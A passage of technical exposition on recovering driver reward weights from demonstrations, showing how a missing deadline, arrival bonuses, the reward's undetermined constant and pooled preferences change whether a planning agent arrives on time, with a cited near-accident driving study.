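Leaving the deadline out of the model also distorts the recovered weights if the demonstrator had one. Suppose the slow driver badly wants to be on time and therefore goes fast on exactly five of the ten stretches. A model without the deadline returns w = 0.67, the weight of a driver with no preference between the two speeds. An agent that makes noisy choices with this weight arrives on time in 62% of attempts, although its demonstrator always does.

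Adding a bonus for arrival helps only if it is large enough. Under the slow driver's weights, each fast stretch lowers the reward by 0.44 units compared with a slow one, so the five needed to arrive in time lower it by 2.2. With a bonus of 2 units, the best plan is still to go slow all the way and miss the meeting, but with a bonus of 3, the best plan is to go fast on exactly five stretches, and the agent always arrives in time. A small error in the bonus can therefore change the arrival rate from 100% to 0%.

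The agent might never set out, because both drivers' rewards consist only of penalties. Even the best trip loses 13.7 units under the fast driver's weights and 15.2 under the slow driver's, so an agent that could stay parked without penalty would do so under either reward. We can't tell from the recordings how large a bonus would prevent this, because they contain only trips that the drivers had already decided to make. Adding 2 units to the reward of every stretch would make both trips worthwhile without changing any choice of speed. Rolland and colleagues' method leaves this kind of constant undetermined. The constant matters if the agent can avoid penalties by ending the trip early or never starting it, but not if the problem goes on forever.

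Averaging drivers' preferences can make it unpredictable whether an agent arrives in time. The pooled weight is 2/3, where the two speeds tie, so a planning agent's behaviour depends on rounding. With w = 0.67 it always goes fast and arrives in time, but with w = 0.66 it always goes slow and never arrives in time. Keeping the drivers' rewards separate would let someone choose the fast driver's weights when there is a meeting and the slow driver's when there isn't. Separate rewards also worked better than pooled ones in the highway simulator.

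*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020) tested a similar idea with copied driving styles instead of recovered rewards. A program learned when to switch between a timid policy and an aggressive one, using a simple hand-written reward for speed and safety. In 100 test runs of each simulated near-accident scenario, it crashed less often than the aggressive policy and about as rarely as the timid one, and it finished faster than the timid one.
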